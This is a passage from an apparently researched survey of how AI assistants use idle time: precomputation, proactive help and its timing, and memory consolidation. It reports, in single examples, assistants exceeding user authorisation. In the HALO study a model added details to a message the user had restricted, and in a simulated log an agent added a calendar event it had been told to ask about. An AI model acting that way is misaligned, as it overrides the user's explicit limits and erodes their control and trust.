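| Qwen3.5-4B | 33.2% | 29.4% | 40.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50.5% | 50.1% | 55.6% |

Sleep-time compute made almost no difference for two models and made the third worse. On the middle level of GAIA, Qwen spent 3,393 tokens during the waits and 7,048 afterwards, compared with 7,126 when it did no idle work. B − b in the formula was therefore only 78 tokens, and accuracy fell from 26.4% to 21.3%. During the waits, the model had invented details about what was coming, and it later relied on them.

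Their own method uses two kinds of draft, one for when the tool returns something useful and one for when it doesn't. When the result arrives, the model may use the drafts or ignore them. On FRAMES, Qwen got 65.3% right when the drafts were optional and 57.3% when it had to follow them, which was no better than having no drafts.

These results are only limited evidence against sleep-time compute. The result of a web search is harder to predict than the last sentence of a maths problem, two of the three models are small, and FRAMES contributed only 50 questions. The researchers also tested sleep-time compute as a rival to their own method and used a simple prompt for it. Still, the original gains clearly don't extend to every kind of waiting.

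Wang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Wait to Reply*, had more success with the short pauses in a conversation. While the user is typing, the model guesses several possible replies and starts reasoning about each one. When the real reply arrives, the software picks the closest guess and checks the prepared reasoning token by token. It accepts each token with probability

min(1, ℓ × p / p̂)

where p is the token's probability given the real reply, p̂ is its probability given the guessed reply, and ℓ sets how lenient the check is. At the first rejected token, the software discards the rest and the model continues from there. Sleep-time compute, by contrast, gives the model the prepared notes whatever the question is.

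The researchers tested this on a yes-or-no guessing game, on medical consultations with simulated patients, and on conversations in which the model has to find out what a user wants. These are the results for Qwen3.6-27B.

| Task | Accuracy, ordinary reasoning | Accuracy, prepared | Delay, ordinary reasoning | Delay, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing game | 81.1% | 82.7% | 2.15 s | 1.03 s |
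| Medical consultation | 46.7% | 47.4% | 2.56 s | 1.43 s |
| Finding out what a user wants | 83.0% | 83.7% | 3.04 s | 2.32 s |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the delay fell by 52%, 44% and 24%. The delay fell less when replies were harder to predict, which fits the 2025 finding about predictable questions. When the researchers deliberately had the model prepare for a wrong reply in the guessing game, accuracy stayed about the same but the delay rose to 2.56 seconds, longer than with no preparation. The method also uses more computation in total, because the model reasons about replies that never come. The delays are estimates for simulated users, based on assumed typing and model output speeds.

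### Preparing the cache instead of the text

A model can also store the results of preparation in a form other than text. When it reads a context, it computes a large set of numbers for each token, called the key-value cache, which it uses as it writes. Prompt caching saves these numbers for reuse. *Deliberation in Latent Space via Differentiable Cache Augmentation* (Liu, Pfeiffer and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) describes a second model, the coprocessor, trained to read the cache and add entries that help the main model predict the text that follows. The coprocessor produces all the entries in a single pass, without writing out any reasoning, and the main model stays unchanged.

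With 64 extra entries, the small model Gemma-2 2B improved from 21.4% to 31.4% on a set of school maths problems and from 52.0% to 56.7% on a broad test of knowledge. Liu and colleagues note that the coprocessor could work offline, while the main model is idle or busy with something else. In these benchmarks, however, it ran once at the end of the prompt, when the question was already there, so the results don't show how well it would prepare for an unknown question. The extra entries also helped less with later tokens, reducing the model's uncertainty (its perplexity) by 3.9% for the next token but by only 1.2% for the 32nd.

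Two later papers come closer to using idle time for preparation. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (2026), the model passes over its context several times, stores what it finds in "fast weights" (internal values it can update as it reads), and then drops that context from its cache. More passes improved its reasoning about material it could no longer look up. *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep* (November 2026) describes a similar process that does not slow the model's writing between sleep phases, and suggests running these phases while the model waits for a tool or the user.

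All three methods require training and access to the model's internals, so a developer who rents a model from a provider can't add them. People also can't read their results. If sleep-time compute writes a wrong travel figure into the manager's notes, she can find and correct it, whereas a mistake in a cache or in fast weights would show up only in the answers.

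## Predicting what the user will need and when to interrupt

Preparation is useful only if the user later needs it, so an assistant with spare time has to predict what the user will probably need. It also has to decide what to do with the result, because unrequested notes might save the user an hour, go unread or break their concentration. *Anticipate and Learn* (Hu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Tencent, describes ProAct, a system that uses numerical scores for both tasks.

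### ProAct's meeting example

In ProAct's worked example, a user asks the assistant to schedule a project review for ten the next morning. The assistant does so. When the conversation pauses, ProAct gives the model the recent conversation and what the memory store contains about the project, such as progress notes, risks and milestones. The model then predicts what the user might need next. Each prediction consists of the need, the reason for expecting it, a confidence between 0 and 1, and a plan for finding the evidence. The software drops predictions with a confidence below 0.6 and keeps at most three of the rest. A separate check of the memory store can add needs where information is missing or out of date.

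Next, the model rates each predicted need z from 0 to 100 on four points: its relevance to the user (r), the gap in what the assistant knows (g), how much the work would add to what is already in memory (v), and its timeliness (τ). The value score is their weighted average:

S(z) = w_r r + w_g g + w_v v + w_τ τ

The weights add up to 1, and by default each is 0.25. A need must score at least 60 before ProAct searches for evidence.

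| Predicted need | r | g | v | τ | S(z) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slides for the review | 95 | 80 | 90 | 95 | 90 | Search now |
| Summary of risks | 90 | 75 | 80 | 85 | 82.5 | Search now |
| Agenda and checklist | 70 | 35 | 40 | 70 | 53.75 | Queue |
| Definitions of project figures | 55 | 70 | 45 | 50 | 55 | Store only |

Priority depends on more than the score. The definitions scored slightly higher than the agenda but got lower priority because they had little to do with the review.

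Before searching, ProAct checks whether its memory already covers the need. If it does, the model reuses the stored evidence. If memory covers only part of the need, ProAct searches for the rest. If memory covers very little, the model splits the need into smaller questions and searches until it has enough evidence. It then writes a short document that records where the evidence came from. For the review, the document is an outline of the slides with progress, risks, next steps and speaker notes.

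ProAct can push a finished document to the user as a notification, queue it for a later reply, or store it silently. To choose, the model estimates the document's value to the user and the cost of interrupting them, and the software calculates

push score = value − cost + 50

and limits the result to between 0 and 100. A score above 40 qualifies for a notification, but ProAct sends only the highest-scoring document from each idle period. The slides have a value of 88 and a cost of 22, which gives the maximum score of 100, so ProAct pushes them. The risk summary scores 76 and would have qualified on its own, but it has to wait in the queue. The agenda, which the assistant can assemble from old templates, scores 35 and goes into storage. ProAct saves all three documents to memory along with their sources, and its next predictions build on them.

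A document whose value equals the disruption it causes scores 50. ProAct's threshold is 40, so it will interrupt the user even when it estimates that the disruption outweighs the document's value by up to 10 points. It also can't ask the user first, though a one-line question about whether they want slides could avoid the whole search. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey, treats silence, asking, helping and acting as alternatives in a single decision.

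### The objective behind the scores

Hu and colleagues derive these steps from a more general objective. ProAct should choose its background work so as to maximise the expected value of

U_future − λ_i C_interrupt − λ_b C_budget − λ_h R_hallucination

U_future is the later benefit to the user, such as less effort or a faster result. The other terms are penalties for interruptions, computation and the risk of hallucination, meaning claims that the evidence doesn't support. Each λ sets the weight of its penalty. A user who hates notifications would want a large λ_i, and a user with a small token budget would want a large λ_b.

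ProAct can't calculate this because the future benefit is unknown while the assistant is idle. It uses the value score as a substitute for that benefit, and the push score weighs this value against interruption. Neither score accounts for how much searching a need requires, so a need that takes one search and a need that takes twenty face the same threshold of 60. Fixed limits on the number of searches control token use instead. The model's confidence also has no further effect once a prediction has passed 0.6, although both confidence and the amount of searching affect whether preparation is worthwhile.

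### Results with simulated users

To test ProAct, Hu and colleagues built ProActEval, a benchmark of 200 invented scenarios in 40 domains such as tax filing, group travel and software releases. Each scenario has a sheet of fictional facts and an ordered list of things the user needs to know. In one scenario, an analyst asks how much their employer contributes to the company's retirement plan, which makes a later question about enrolling predictable. The list marks such links and is hidden from the assistant. One model plays the user and generates questions about the next need the assistant hasn't already covered. Another model checks each reply against the fact sheet.

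The researchers compared ProAct with an assistant that did no background work and with one that searched during idle time without first predicting the user's needs. The table shows averages per scenario.

| | No background work | Undirected search | ProAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns until all essential needs are met | 8.11 | 8.04 | 6.91 |
| Turns in which the user had to ask | 9.14 | 9.04 | 8.08 |
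| Share of claims without support | 13.2% | 12.4% | 9.5% |
| Predictable needs met before the user asked | 0% | 0% | 42.8% |
| Background tokens | 0 | 69,800 | 111,800 |

Compared with no background work, ProAct took 14.8% fewer turns, reduced the user's effort by 11.7% and lowered the hallucination rate by 28.1%. Undirected search used 69,800 tokens and achieved very little, so most of the gain depended on prediction. In absolute terms, the user asked roughly one fewer question per conversation, and ProAct used 111,800 background tokens to achieve that. At Claude Opus 5.5's prices, those tokens would cost 45 cents if they were all input and $2.24 if all output.

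Raising the search budget from 4 to 16 on 50 of the scenarios increased the share of predictable needs that ProAct met in advance from 25.3% to 43.2%. But the number of turns levelled off or fluctuated while token use kept rising.

A much simpler method shortened conversations almost as much as ProAct. The researchers adapted a prompt from *Proactive Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) that has GPT-4o consider proposing a task at every turn, and they gave the model the whole fact sheet each time. By the judge's count, this method met only 32 of 1,572 predictable needs in advance, against 703 for ProAct. Yet its conversations took 7.15 turns, achieving about four-fifths of ProAct's saving without any background search. Fuller answers to the current question may therefore save many of the same turns. The analyst's conversation is consistent with this. ProAct finished it in six turns instead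 of nine, but two of the three turns saved came from its first reply, which happened to mention enrolment and another later topic before the prediction step had run.

Preparation sometimes made the assistant less helpful. In a scenario about a museum's conservation work, the assistant without background work met all 14 needs, while ProAct met seven. Hu and colleagues suggest that unrequested material can take up space the main answer needs. ProAct correctly anticipated something in 192 scenarios, but the user's effort did not fall in 82 of them.

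The simulated user reads everything and never gets annoyed, so the benchmark can't measure the objective's penalty for interruptions. Each scenario also had to contain enough predictable needs, so the results show that a model can use predictability where it exists, but not how much of someone's working week is predictable. The tested models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, are far weaker than current ones.

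### How often models offer unwanted help

For the earlier *Proactive Agent* project, Lu and colleagues recorded people's activity on their computers, had models propose tasks in response, and asked human annotators whether they would accept each proposal. An agent's decision counts as correct if the user accepts the task it proposes, or if it proposes nothing when the user needs nothing.

Lu and colleagues trained a model to imitate the annotators and used it to grade other models on 233 events. The best was a small model they had trained on 6,790 simulated events. Its F1 score, which combines the share of its offers that were right with the share of real needs it caught, was 66.47%.

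*HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) again used human judges, this time to assess current models. It used 400 scenarios built around simulated email, calendar, chat and payment apps. At various points in each scenario, a model could look through the user's files and databases and then do nothing, draw the user's attention to something, prepare something, or act. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses from ten models. A response was acceptable if it gave useful, well-founded help at the right time and to the right extent, or if it rightly did nothing. The table shows six of the ten models.

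| Model | Acceptable | Did not intervene | Too early | Too much | Reasoning tokens per response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.9% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 14,990 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8% | 31.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 3,480 |
| Grok 4.7 | 65.3% | 3.6% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 5,040 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 56.6% | 2.6% | 24.3% | 16.1% | 5,420 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.8% | 3.9% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 3,800 |
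| GPT-5.6 Luna | 51.8% | 2.5% | 26.3% | 14.8% | 360 |

Of the 3,575 responses that the annotators rejected, 61.2% came too early or went too far, which is 27% of all responses. The two best models held back most often. Gemini 3.1 Pro intervened far more often than Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same points in the same scenarios, and its acceptability there was 14.8 percentage points lower.

Gemini 3.8 Flash ran an average of 16.7 commands when it rightly did nothing and 14.7 before an acceptable intervention, so holding back didn't save effort.

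Models seem to give better reminders when they look things up first. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had read something in the user's files or databases, and 40.8% of reminders from models that had not. The difference shrank to about nine percentage points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same points and adjusted for differences between models.

Even a well-informed model can do more than the user authorised. In one scenario, the user had allowed a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning.

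These percentages don't show how often assistants overstep in daily use, since the researchers designed the mix of situations. Only one annotator judged each response, and the annotators had similar backgrounds.

More reasoning can lead a model to make unwanted offers of help. *ProAgentBench* (2026), a benchmark based on real computer use, includes a case in which someone is just browsing, with a page about Google Gemini among the open tabs. Asked to answer without step-by-step reasoning, the model correctly answered that the user needed no help. When it reasoned step by step, it supposed that the user might be doing research, concluded that they might need help, and offered to find information. A background run whose purpose is to look for something useful could easily make the same mistake.

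### Thinking without speaking

A model can limit interruptions by thinking often but sharing only a few of its thoughts. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Conversational Agents with Inner Thoughts*, built a chatbot for group conversations that works this way. They first had 24 people chat in groups of three, then use the transcripts to explain why they had spoken or held back. Participants cited relevance most often, with 77 mentions. They also spoke up to supply missing information, and kept quiet to avoid repeating a point or to leave room for others. The researchers turned eight such considerations into instructions for rating thoughts.

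Whenever someone sends a message, or nobody has written for ten seconds, the software retrieves related memories and the model writes several short thoughts that the group can't see. For each one, the model gives reasons for and against saying it and rates its motivation to speak from 1 to 5. Liu and colleagues had noticed that asking for both sides made inflated ratings less common. The software then calculates

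score = (average rating, weighted by the model's probabilities) × 1.02^s

where s is the number of steps since the chatbot last spoke. When the floor is open, the chatbot expresses its best thought if the score passes a threshold. A separate threshold governs whether it may interrupt when someone else is due to answer.

More than 82% of the time, participants preferred this chatbot to one that predicted who would speak next. Such prediction works poorly when anyone may speak. In that situation, GPT-4o named the right person 12.1% of the time, compared with 12.7% for random guessing.

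A personal assistant should use the method without the factor 1.02^s, because silence is normal for an assistant working overnight. The factor doubles a score after 35 silent steps, which keeps a chatbot from disappearing from a conversation. An assistant with a half-hourly heartbeat would reach 35 steps in less than 18 hours, and would then start announcing trivial thoughts because it had been quiet.

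### When people accept interruptions

Field studies show that the timing of an interruption matters a great deal. In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) added unrequested code-quality suggestions to a JetBrains programming tool. Fifteen professional developers used it for five days in their normal work. The suggestions appeared at three moments.

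| Moment | Suggestions | Opened | Dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the developer commits a finished change | 155 | 52% | not given |
| After an unclear request to the AI | 35 | 46% | 23% |
| After the developer declines an AI edit | 39 | 31% | 62% |

A developer who has just committed a change is between tasks, and one participant described still being in the mindset of wanting to submit good code. Suggestions that follow a rejected edit arrive mid-task, when the developer has already refused help once, and one participant compared them to advertising.

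Developers also took 45 seconds to respond to code from unrequested suggestions, compared with 101 seconds for code from conversations they had started themselves. Kuo and colleagues take this as a sign that the suggestions fitted the developers' thinking, but it may also mean that developers bring harder problems to the AI when they start the conversation. Despite the good timing, only 27% of participants rated the suggestions reliable.

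In *Designing Proactive Thought Partners for Writing* (2026), Zhang, Davis and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Cornell University studied 16 people at a large software company who wrote with AI "partners" for a week. Each participant defined the partners' roles, such as supplying evidence or challenging an argument, and described when each partner should step in. When the writer paused, finished a sentence or selected text, a model checked whether any partner was relevant. If so, a small tag appeared beside the draft and faded after 15 seconds unless the writer clicked it.

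The writers ignored 58% of the 1,100 tags. They ignored 64% of those that followed a pause, 56% after a sentence and 35% after a text selection. A pause is a poor signal because writers stop typing both when they are stuck and when they are concentrating. Selecting text at least shows which passage the writer is thinking about.

Even so, participants rated the timing 7.9 out of 10 and the helpfulness 8.1. They could dismiss a tag by continuing to type, so a mistimed one took almost no effort to dismiss. They all used AI for writing at least weekly, and other people might be less tolerant.

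Useful advice doesn't make up for intrusive interruptions. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), a study of an AI helper for a game, four of ten players complained that the helper interrupted them. It commented after every move, even when a player was halfway through a change. The players rarely objected to the advice itself, and several liked the same kind of explanation when they had asked for it.

Software can easily detect a commit, but many natural breaks are not so easy to detect. *Great! The Next Step Is* (Andrist, Bohus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could recognise them in recordings of people following instructions for tasks such as making a badge. The models had to judge when each step was complete so that an assistant could give the next instruction. The researchers tried asking the model once a second, and also letting it estimate how long the step would take and asking again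 when that time was up. For comparison, they used a timer set to an expert's time plus ten seconds.

| Method | Steps where the next instruction came too early | Share of avoidable waiting saved |
|---|---|---|
| Timer | 18.7% | 23.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video, asked every second | 47.9% | 45.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, choosing when to check again | 11.0% | 31.9% |
| GPT-5.1, choosing when to check again | 48.8% | 27.7% |

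Few of the combinations Andrist and colleagues tried beat the timer. Letting Gemini choose when to check next gave the best balance and takes far fewer requests than asking every second, but the same method gave GPT-5.1 the highest error rate in the table. They left out slower reasoning models, which might do better, and considered the error rates still too high for a useful trial with live users.

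Working overnight avoids most of the difficulty of deciding when to interrupt, because the user is away. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (Oh, Do and colleagues, 2026) asked 30 people to judge written scenarios. Participants accepted correct help only 26.7% of the time if it competed with what they were doing. They accepted help prepared while they slept 97.8% of the time, even if they would have to correct it in the morning. When immediate help would take ten minutes to review and caused no other conflict, they still preferred to have it done overnight 64.4% of the time. The scenarios were hypothetical, and people might feel differently after correcting an assistant's drafts every morning for a month.

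Models are still poor at putting off less urgent work. Oh and colleagues also ran nine models in simulations lasting seven to ten days, using three different agent programs. Claude Opus 5 correctly prioritised urgent work and deferred competing tasks 51.7% of the time, and every other model scored below 20%. The researchers switched reasoning off for the main comparison, but large gaps remained when they turned it on for one model.

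The 30 participants also read week-long logs in which the agent's work was always correct but the agent sometimes did more than the user wanted. In one log, the user had told the agent to always ask before adding study sessions to the calendar. It asked on the second day, but on the fourth it added a session without asking, though at a suitable time. On a five-point scale, trust fell by 1.86 points on average after such a lapse and rose by only 1.27 when the agent respected the user's wishes again. In logs with a single lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants rated the agent's final intervention as entirely appropriate.

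## Reviewing past sessions and looking for new ideas

An assistant can also use idle time for work that isn't meant for any particular upcoming request. It can review its records of past sessions and reorganise what it has stored, or look for connections that nobody has asked about. Companies already offer developers tools for reviewing and reorganising, but the search for new connections is mostly a proposal and has had few tests.

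Memory needs reviewing because agents usually write it piecemeal. Suppose the manager's assistant notes in March that she sends her monthly report as a PDF. In April it saves nearly the same note again, and in June it adds that the finance department now wants a spreadsheet. Each note made sense at the time, but together the notes include a duplicate and a contradiction, and the model has to read all three.

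### Dreaming in Claude Managed Agents

In May 2026, Anthropic released a research preview of a review process it calls dreaming, for developers who use its Managed Agents service. According to the developer guide, *Dreams*, the developer chooses a model and supplies one existing memory store and 1 to 100 transcripts of past sessions. The model reads the transcripts and reorganises a copy of the store, merging duplicates, replacing outdated or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adding patterns it has found across the sessions.

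A dream takes between a few minutes and a few hours, depending mainly on the number of transcripts. The developer can watch what the model reads and writes, or look at the record afterwards. The dream leaves the original memory store unchanged and creates a new one, which the developer can inspect and edit, then attach to future sessions or delete. Anthropic also lets developers skip this review and have dreams update memory automatically.

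Developers can add general instructions, such as to focus on coding style and ignore one-off debugging notes. An instruction to change a specific sentence usually has no effect, and Anthropic tells developers to make such edits in the store themselves.

In the manager's case, a dream would probably merge the two PDF notes and replace them with the spreadsheet rule. This is right if the finance department has changed its policy. But if she sent a spreadsheet only once, for one auditor, the dream might turn that exception into a rule.

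Because a dream can read sessions from several agents, it can find mistakes they all make or preferences a whole team shares. Anthropic reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a legal AI company whose agents now keep lessons such as workarounds for particular file types. Anthropic doesn't give the original rate or describe the tasks, so the figure is hard to apply to anyone else. Dreams are billed at standard token rates. If 100 transcripts contain 20,000 tokens each, just reading them once with Claude Opus 5.5 costs $8.

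### Letta's sleep-time agents

Letta gives the work to a background agent that runs alongside the main one, as described in *Sleep-time agents*. The main agent talks to the user and can search past conversations. The background agent maintains "memory blocks", labelled sections of the main agent's context, each with a character limit. After every five steps by the main agent, the software sends the new messages to the background agent, which revises the blocks. Developers can change this interval, but Letta recommends about five or ten steps, because more frequent reviews use many tokens and bring diminishing returns.

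| | Anthropic's dreaming | Letta's sleep-time agents |
|---|---|---|
| What it reads | One memory store and up to 100 transcripts | The memory blocks and the newest messages |
| Where it writes | A separate new store | The blocks the main agent is using |
| When changes take effect | When the developer attaches the new store, or automatically | Immediately |

The main agent can read the memory at any time, even while the background agent is revising it (Letta, 2025). Edits, including mistaken ones, can therefore take effect quickly. A preference that the manager mentions at nine can affect a draft at ten, whereas with a nightly dream it wouldn't affect drafts until the next day.

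### What a nightly review achieves

*Can an LLM dream?* (Zou, 2026) tested nightly reviews with Claude Opus 5.5. The agent went through ten simulated days of conversation, each 130,000 tokens long, which is roughly what an American reads and hears in a day. Every night, the model read the day's transcript and its existing memory, then added, updated or merged notes. The memory was limited to 19,500 tokens after the first night, rising to 117,000 after the tenth, so the model had to leave out most of the material. A comparison version of the agent did no review and kept only the most recent messages that fit.

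| After ten nights | No review | Nightly review |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 14% | 76% |
| Questions that need several sessions, answered correctly | 0% | 71% |
| Facts about the user applied to a similar task | 8% | 64% |
| Facts about the user applied to a different kind of task | 8% | 53% |

The last two rows concern facts that the user never stated as instructions. One simulated user only ever had about 15 minutes at a time, and once had to leave a plant half repotted with its roots exposed. An agent that had noticed this would divide later jobs into short parts with clear stopping points.

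The version without a review was easy to beat because it had lost almost everything from the earlier days. The experiment doesn't show whether a nightly review is better than keeping every transcript and searching it when needed. The 30 runs cost about $1,990 in calls to Claude, or $66 for each ten-day run with its tests. *MindMemOS* (2026), which describes another memory system, also found that dreaming improved accuracy on facts that had changed over time and moved about a fifth of the active memories into an archive.

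### Moving context into fast weights

A model can also store the results of a review inside itself, in its fast weights. In *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Maryland used hybrid models that have two kinds of layer. Attention layers use the key-value cache, which grows with the context. The other layers keep the fast weights in a fixed-size table, S, and update it after each token. In its simplest form, the update is

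S_t = α_t S_(t−1) + β_t v_t k_tᵀ

where k_t and v_t are a key and a value that the model computes from the token, β_t sets how strongly the layer writes them into the table, and α_t sets how much of the old content it keeps.

The model makes N passes over a full context window, clears the cache, and then answers later questions in a single pass, using only S and the tokens that have arrived since. With N = 1, this is an ordinary hybrid model. The researchers trained the models on the accuracy of their answers after this "sleep", so the models learned what to write into S.

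In one test, the model read four strings of 24 zeros and ones and had to give the first digit of each after 32 steps of Rule 110, a fixed rule that changes each digit according to its neighbours. The other tests in the table are arithmetic problems with distracting text.

| Task | One pass | More passes |
|---|---|---|
| 32 steps of Rule 110 | About 10% | About 20% with two, over 30% with three or four |
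| Six operations, Ouro 1.4B | 41.9% | 61.5% with four |
| Eight operations, Ouro 1.4B | 21.0% | 27.2% with four |
| Six operations, Jet-Nemotron 2B | 74.2% | 81.2% with six |
| Eight operations, Jet-Nemotron 2B | 35.1% | 38.8% with six |

Extra passes helped most when the answer took many steps to work out. On problems with two or four operations, one pass was often nearly enough.

The arithmetic results are weaker evidence about idle-time reviews than they seem, because the researchers put each question before the text, so the model had the question to guide it during sleep. They ran a fairer test with a shuffled chain of links. The model had to name the item a given number of links after a starting point, and it received the question only after clearing its cache. With one pass, the model made little progress on questions with four or more links, and only the model with four passes began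 to improve on questions with 16. The models are small, and the compute needed to train them grows roughly in proportion to N.

### Errors that no attacker planted

A review can go wrong even when no attacker has planted a false memory. Zou damaged some of the transcripts before the nightly review to test a theory that distorted dreams help people generalise. Inserting passages from *Moby-Dick* had no consistent effect on recall. In the one run that Zou checked, the model had written 112 notes marking content as corrupted and had stored nothing from the novel.

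Plausible mistakes did far more damage. When Zou changed details in 40% of the messages, recall fell from 76% to 60%. The model often stored the wrong detail even when another message contained the right one. In those cases it answered 40% of the questions correctly, compared with 75% with undamaged transcripts. A mistyped figure in a colleague's email is therefore a greater risk for the manager's assistant than a page of gibberish.

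Memory can also deteriorate even when every record is correct. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 puzzles about patterns in coloured grids that it could already solve without memory. The model received the correct solutions one at a time and revised its stored lessons after each. After several rounds, it solved only about 54% of the same puzzles. When it wrote its lessons from all the solutions at once, it still solved all 19.

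The model combined experiences that didn't belong together and dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied. In a simulated household, lessons about moving objects misled agents when they had to clean the object first. Lessons drawn from examples that were too similar failed on slight variations of them. In a shopping task, one stored procedure made the agent keep clicking to the next page instead of buying, and removing that procedure raised its success rate.

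The manager's assistant could make the same kind of mistake. Suppose the manager declines two Friday meetings because she is at a conference, and the assistant's review stores the lesson that she doesn't take meetings on Fridays. The records of both meetings are accurate, but the lesson leaves out the conference.

To find out which part of the process caused the damage, Zhang and colleagues restricted what the model could do at each update. These are GPT-5.4's scores on the puzzles after 400 steps.

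| How the model updates its memory | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrites existing lessons | 43.2% |
| Only adds lessons, and sees the old ones | 50.0% |
| Adds and deletes lessons, but doesn't edit them | 64.0% |
| Only adds lessons, and doesn't see the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keeps the original records and writes no lessons | 76.6% |

Letta's background agent uses the riskiest of these methods, rewriting existing memory blocks. Anthropic's dreams leave the old store intact, so a developer can go back to it. But if each dream starts from the output of the last one, the model still reads its earlier lessons, and an early mistake can affect every later version.

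More capable models still have this problem to some extent. Zhang and colleagues let four models manage their own memory in a coding agent. All four improved at first and then declined. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80%, and then fell to 68%. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58% and then fell to 48%, which was still higher than its score without memory.

In Zou's study, by contrast, recall showed no downward trend for questions up to ten nights old. The tasks and the number of updates may explain the difference. Zou's agent mostly had to keep facts about a user, and it made ten updates. Zhang and colleagues asked their model for general lessons about how to solve problems, and it made as many as hundreds of updates. A personal assistant stores both facts and lessons, and on this evidence the lessons need more checking.

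A wrong rule can also create the evidence that seems to confirm it. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) calls this error reproduction. Once the assistant has stored the rule about Fridays, it stops offering Fridays. When it reviews past sessions two months later, it finds no Friday meetings in the calendar and infers the rule again. Deleting the original note doesn't help if the assistant can still review the sessions that the note influenced. Wang and colleagues found associations between earlier and later rules that fit this explanation but don't prove it.

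The proposed remedy is to keep records of what happened, write new lessons from them for each task, and discard those lessons afterwards. This worked better than storing lessons alone in all nine combinations of model and task set. It reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the records still include actions that earlier lessons influenced. For a background assistant, it also adds a delay that the tests didn't measure, since the user has to wait while the model writes the lessons after the request arrives.

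### Catching a mistaken lesson

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends that a person or an automated test check every dream's changes before they reach the live memory, because a wrongly resolved conflict can make an agent worse without anyone noticing. For example, a developer could keep a list of requests with known correct responses and run it against the old and new stores. A request to book a meeting next Friday would expose the mistaken rule, but only if it was on the list.

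If the rule gets through, the developer's next step is to find its source. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* says that every change creates a permanent version of the memory, and Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that records which agent and session each memory came from. Developers can return to an earlier version, remove content from the history, or make a shared store read-only so that one agent's mistake can't spread to the others. In a case of error reproduction, the log would show that the rule came from a recent session in which the agent had avoided Fridays. To find the original mistake, the developer would then have to check which memories the agent had read in that session.

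A background process can also test the assistant's memory. *Remember Before You're Asked* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes MemDream, a system that writes questions a user might ask and checks whether it can retrieve the notes needed to answer them. In the paper's example, a user's nut allergy and taste in baking are in separate notes, so the assistant suggests a cake with nuts. MemDream finds and adds the missing link before the user asks. When notes seem unhelpful, it cuts their weight in searches to a fifth rather than deleting them, and it can restore them later.

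MemDream scored 4 and 9 points higher than the best rival systems on two memory benchmarks. But it copies the expected answer to each question word for word from a stored note, which keeps the model from inventing answers but also lets a false note pass the test. For example, MemDream can test whether the assistant will retrieve the rule that the manager avoids Fridays, but not whether that rule is true.

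### The day-dreaming loop

The essayist Gwern proposed a freer use of idle time in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025). People sometimes have an idea about something they weren't thinking about, and Gwern suggests that the brain may be testing combinations of memories in the background. The essay describes how a language model could do the same:

1. Pick two items at random from the memory store.
2. Ask a model to find a connection between them that isn't obvious, such as an analogy, a contradiction or a hypothesis.
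3. Ask a critic, which can be another model, to score the result from 1 to 10 for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the result if it scores well, and otherwise discard it.
5. Start again, with the stored ideas now among the items to pick from.

Suppose the loop picks one note saying that the manager's travel budget is overspent and another saying that two colleagues arrive by train the night before the weekly Monday meeting. The model might suggest moving the meeting to Monday afternoon, which would save two hotel nights a week. Far more often, the loop would pick notes such as her dentist's address and a printer manual, and the model would find no useful connection between them.

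The loop works only if judging an idea is easier than having one, just as laughing at a pun is easier than thinking of it. Gwern thinks combining notes in pairs is enough, because a good pair becomes a single item that can later be combined with a third note. The loop is unlikely to run out of material, since a store of 1,000 notes contains 499,500 pairs and each new note adds at least 1,000 more.

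### The cost of a useful idea

Gwern calls the cost of failed attempts a "daydreaming tax". If one attempt costs c and a share h of attempts produces something useful, each useful idea costs c/h, assuming that the critic makes no mistakes. An attempt in which the model and the critic together read 2,000 tokens and write 2,000 costs 4.8 cents with Claude Opus 5.5 and 0.12 cents with Claude Haiku 5.5.

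| Useful ideas | Cost of each with Opus 5.5 | Cost of each with Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $4.80 | $0.12 |
| 1 in 1,000 | $48 | $1.20 |
| 1 in 10,000 | $480 | $12 |

The rates are illustrative, and Haiku would probably produce fewer good ideas than Opus. Trying every pair in a store of 1,000 notes would cost about $24,000 with Opus.

Real critics also make mistakes, and when good ideas are rare, those mistakes matter more than the price of tokens. Suppose one idea in 1,000 is useful, and the critic accepts 90% of useful ideas and 5% of useless ones. Out of 10,000 ideas, it accepts nine useful ones and about 500 useless ones. The manager would have to read 57 suggestions for each useful one, which takes almost two hours at two minutes per suggestion. If nobody reads them, the useless ideas stay in memory and become material for further attempts.

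Gwern estimates, as a rough upper limit based on the human brain, that background thinking might take 20 times as much computation as the work people ask for. Someone who pays $10 a month for answers would then pay up to $200 more for background thinking. Gwern expects that few ordinary users would accept this, and that AI companies might instead run the background thinking themselves and train small, cheap models on the results.

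### Whether breakthroughs need idle thought

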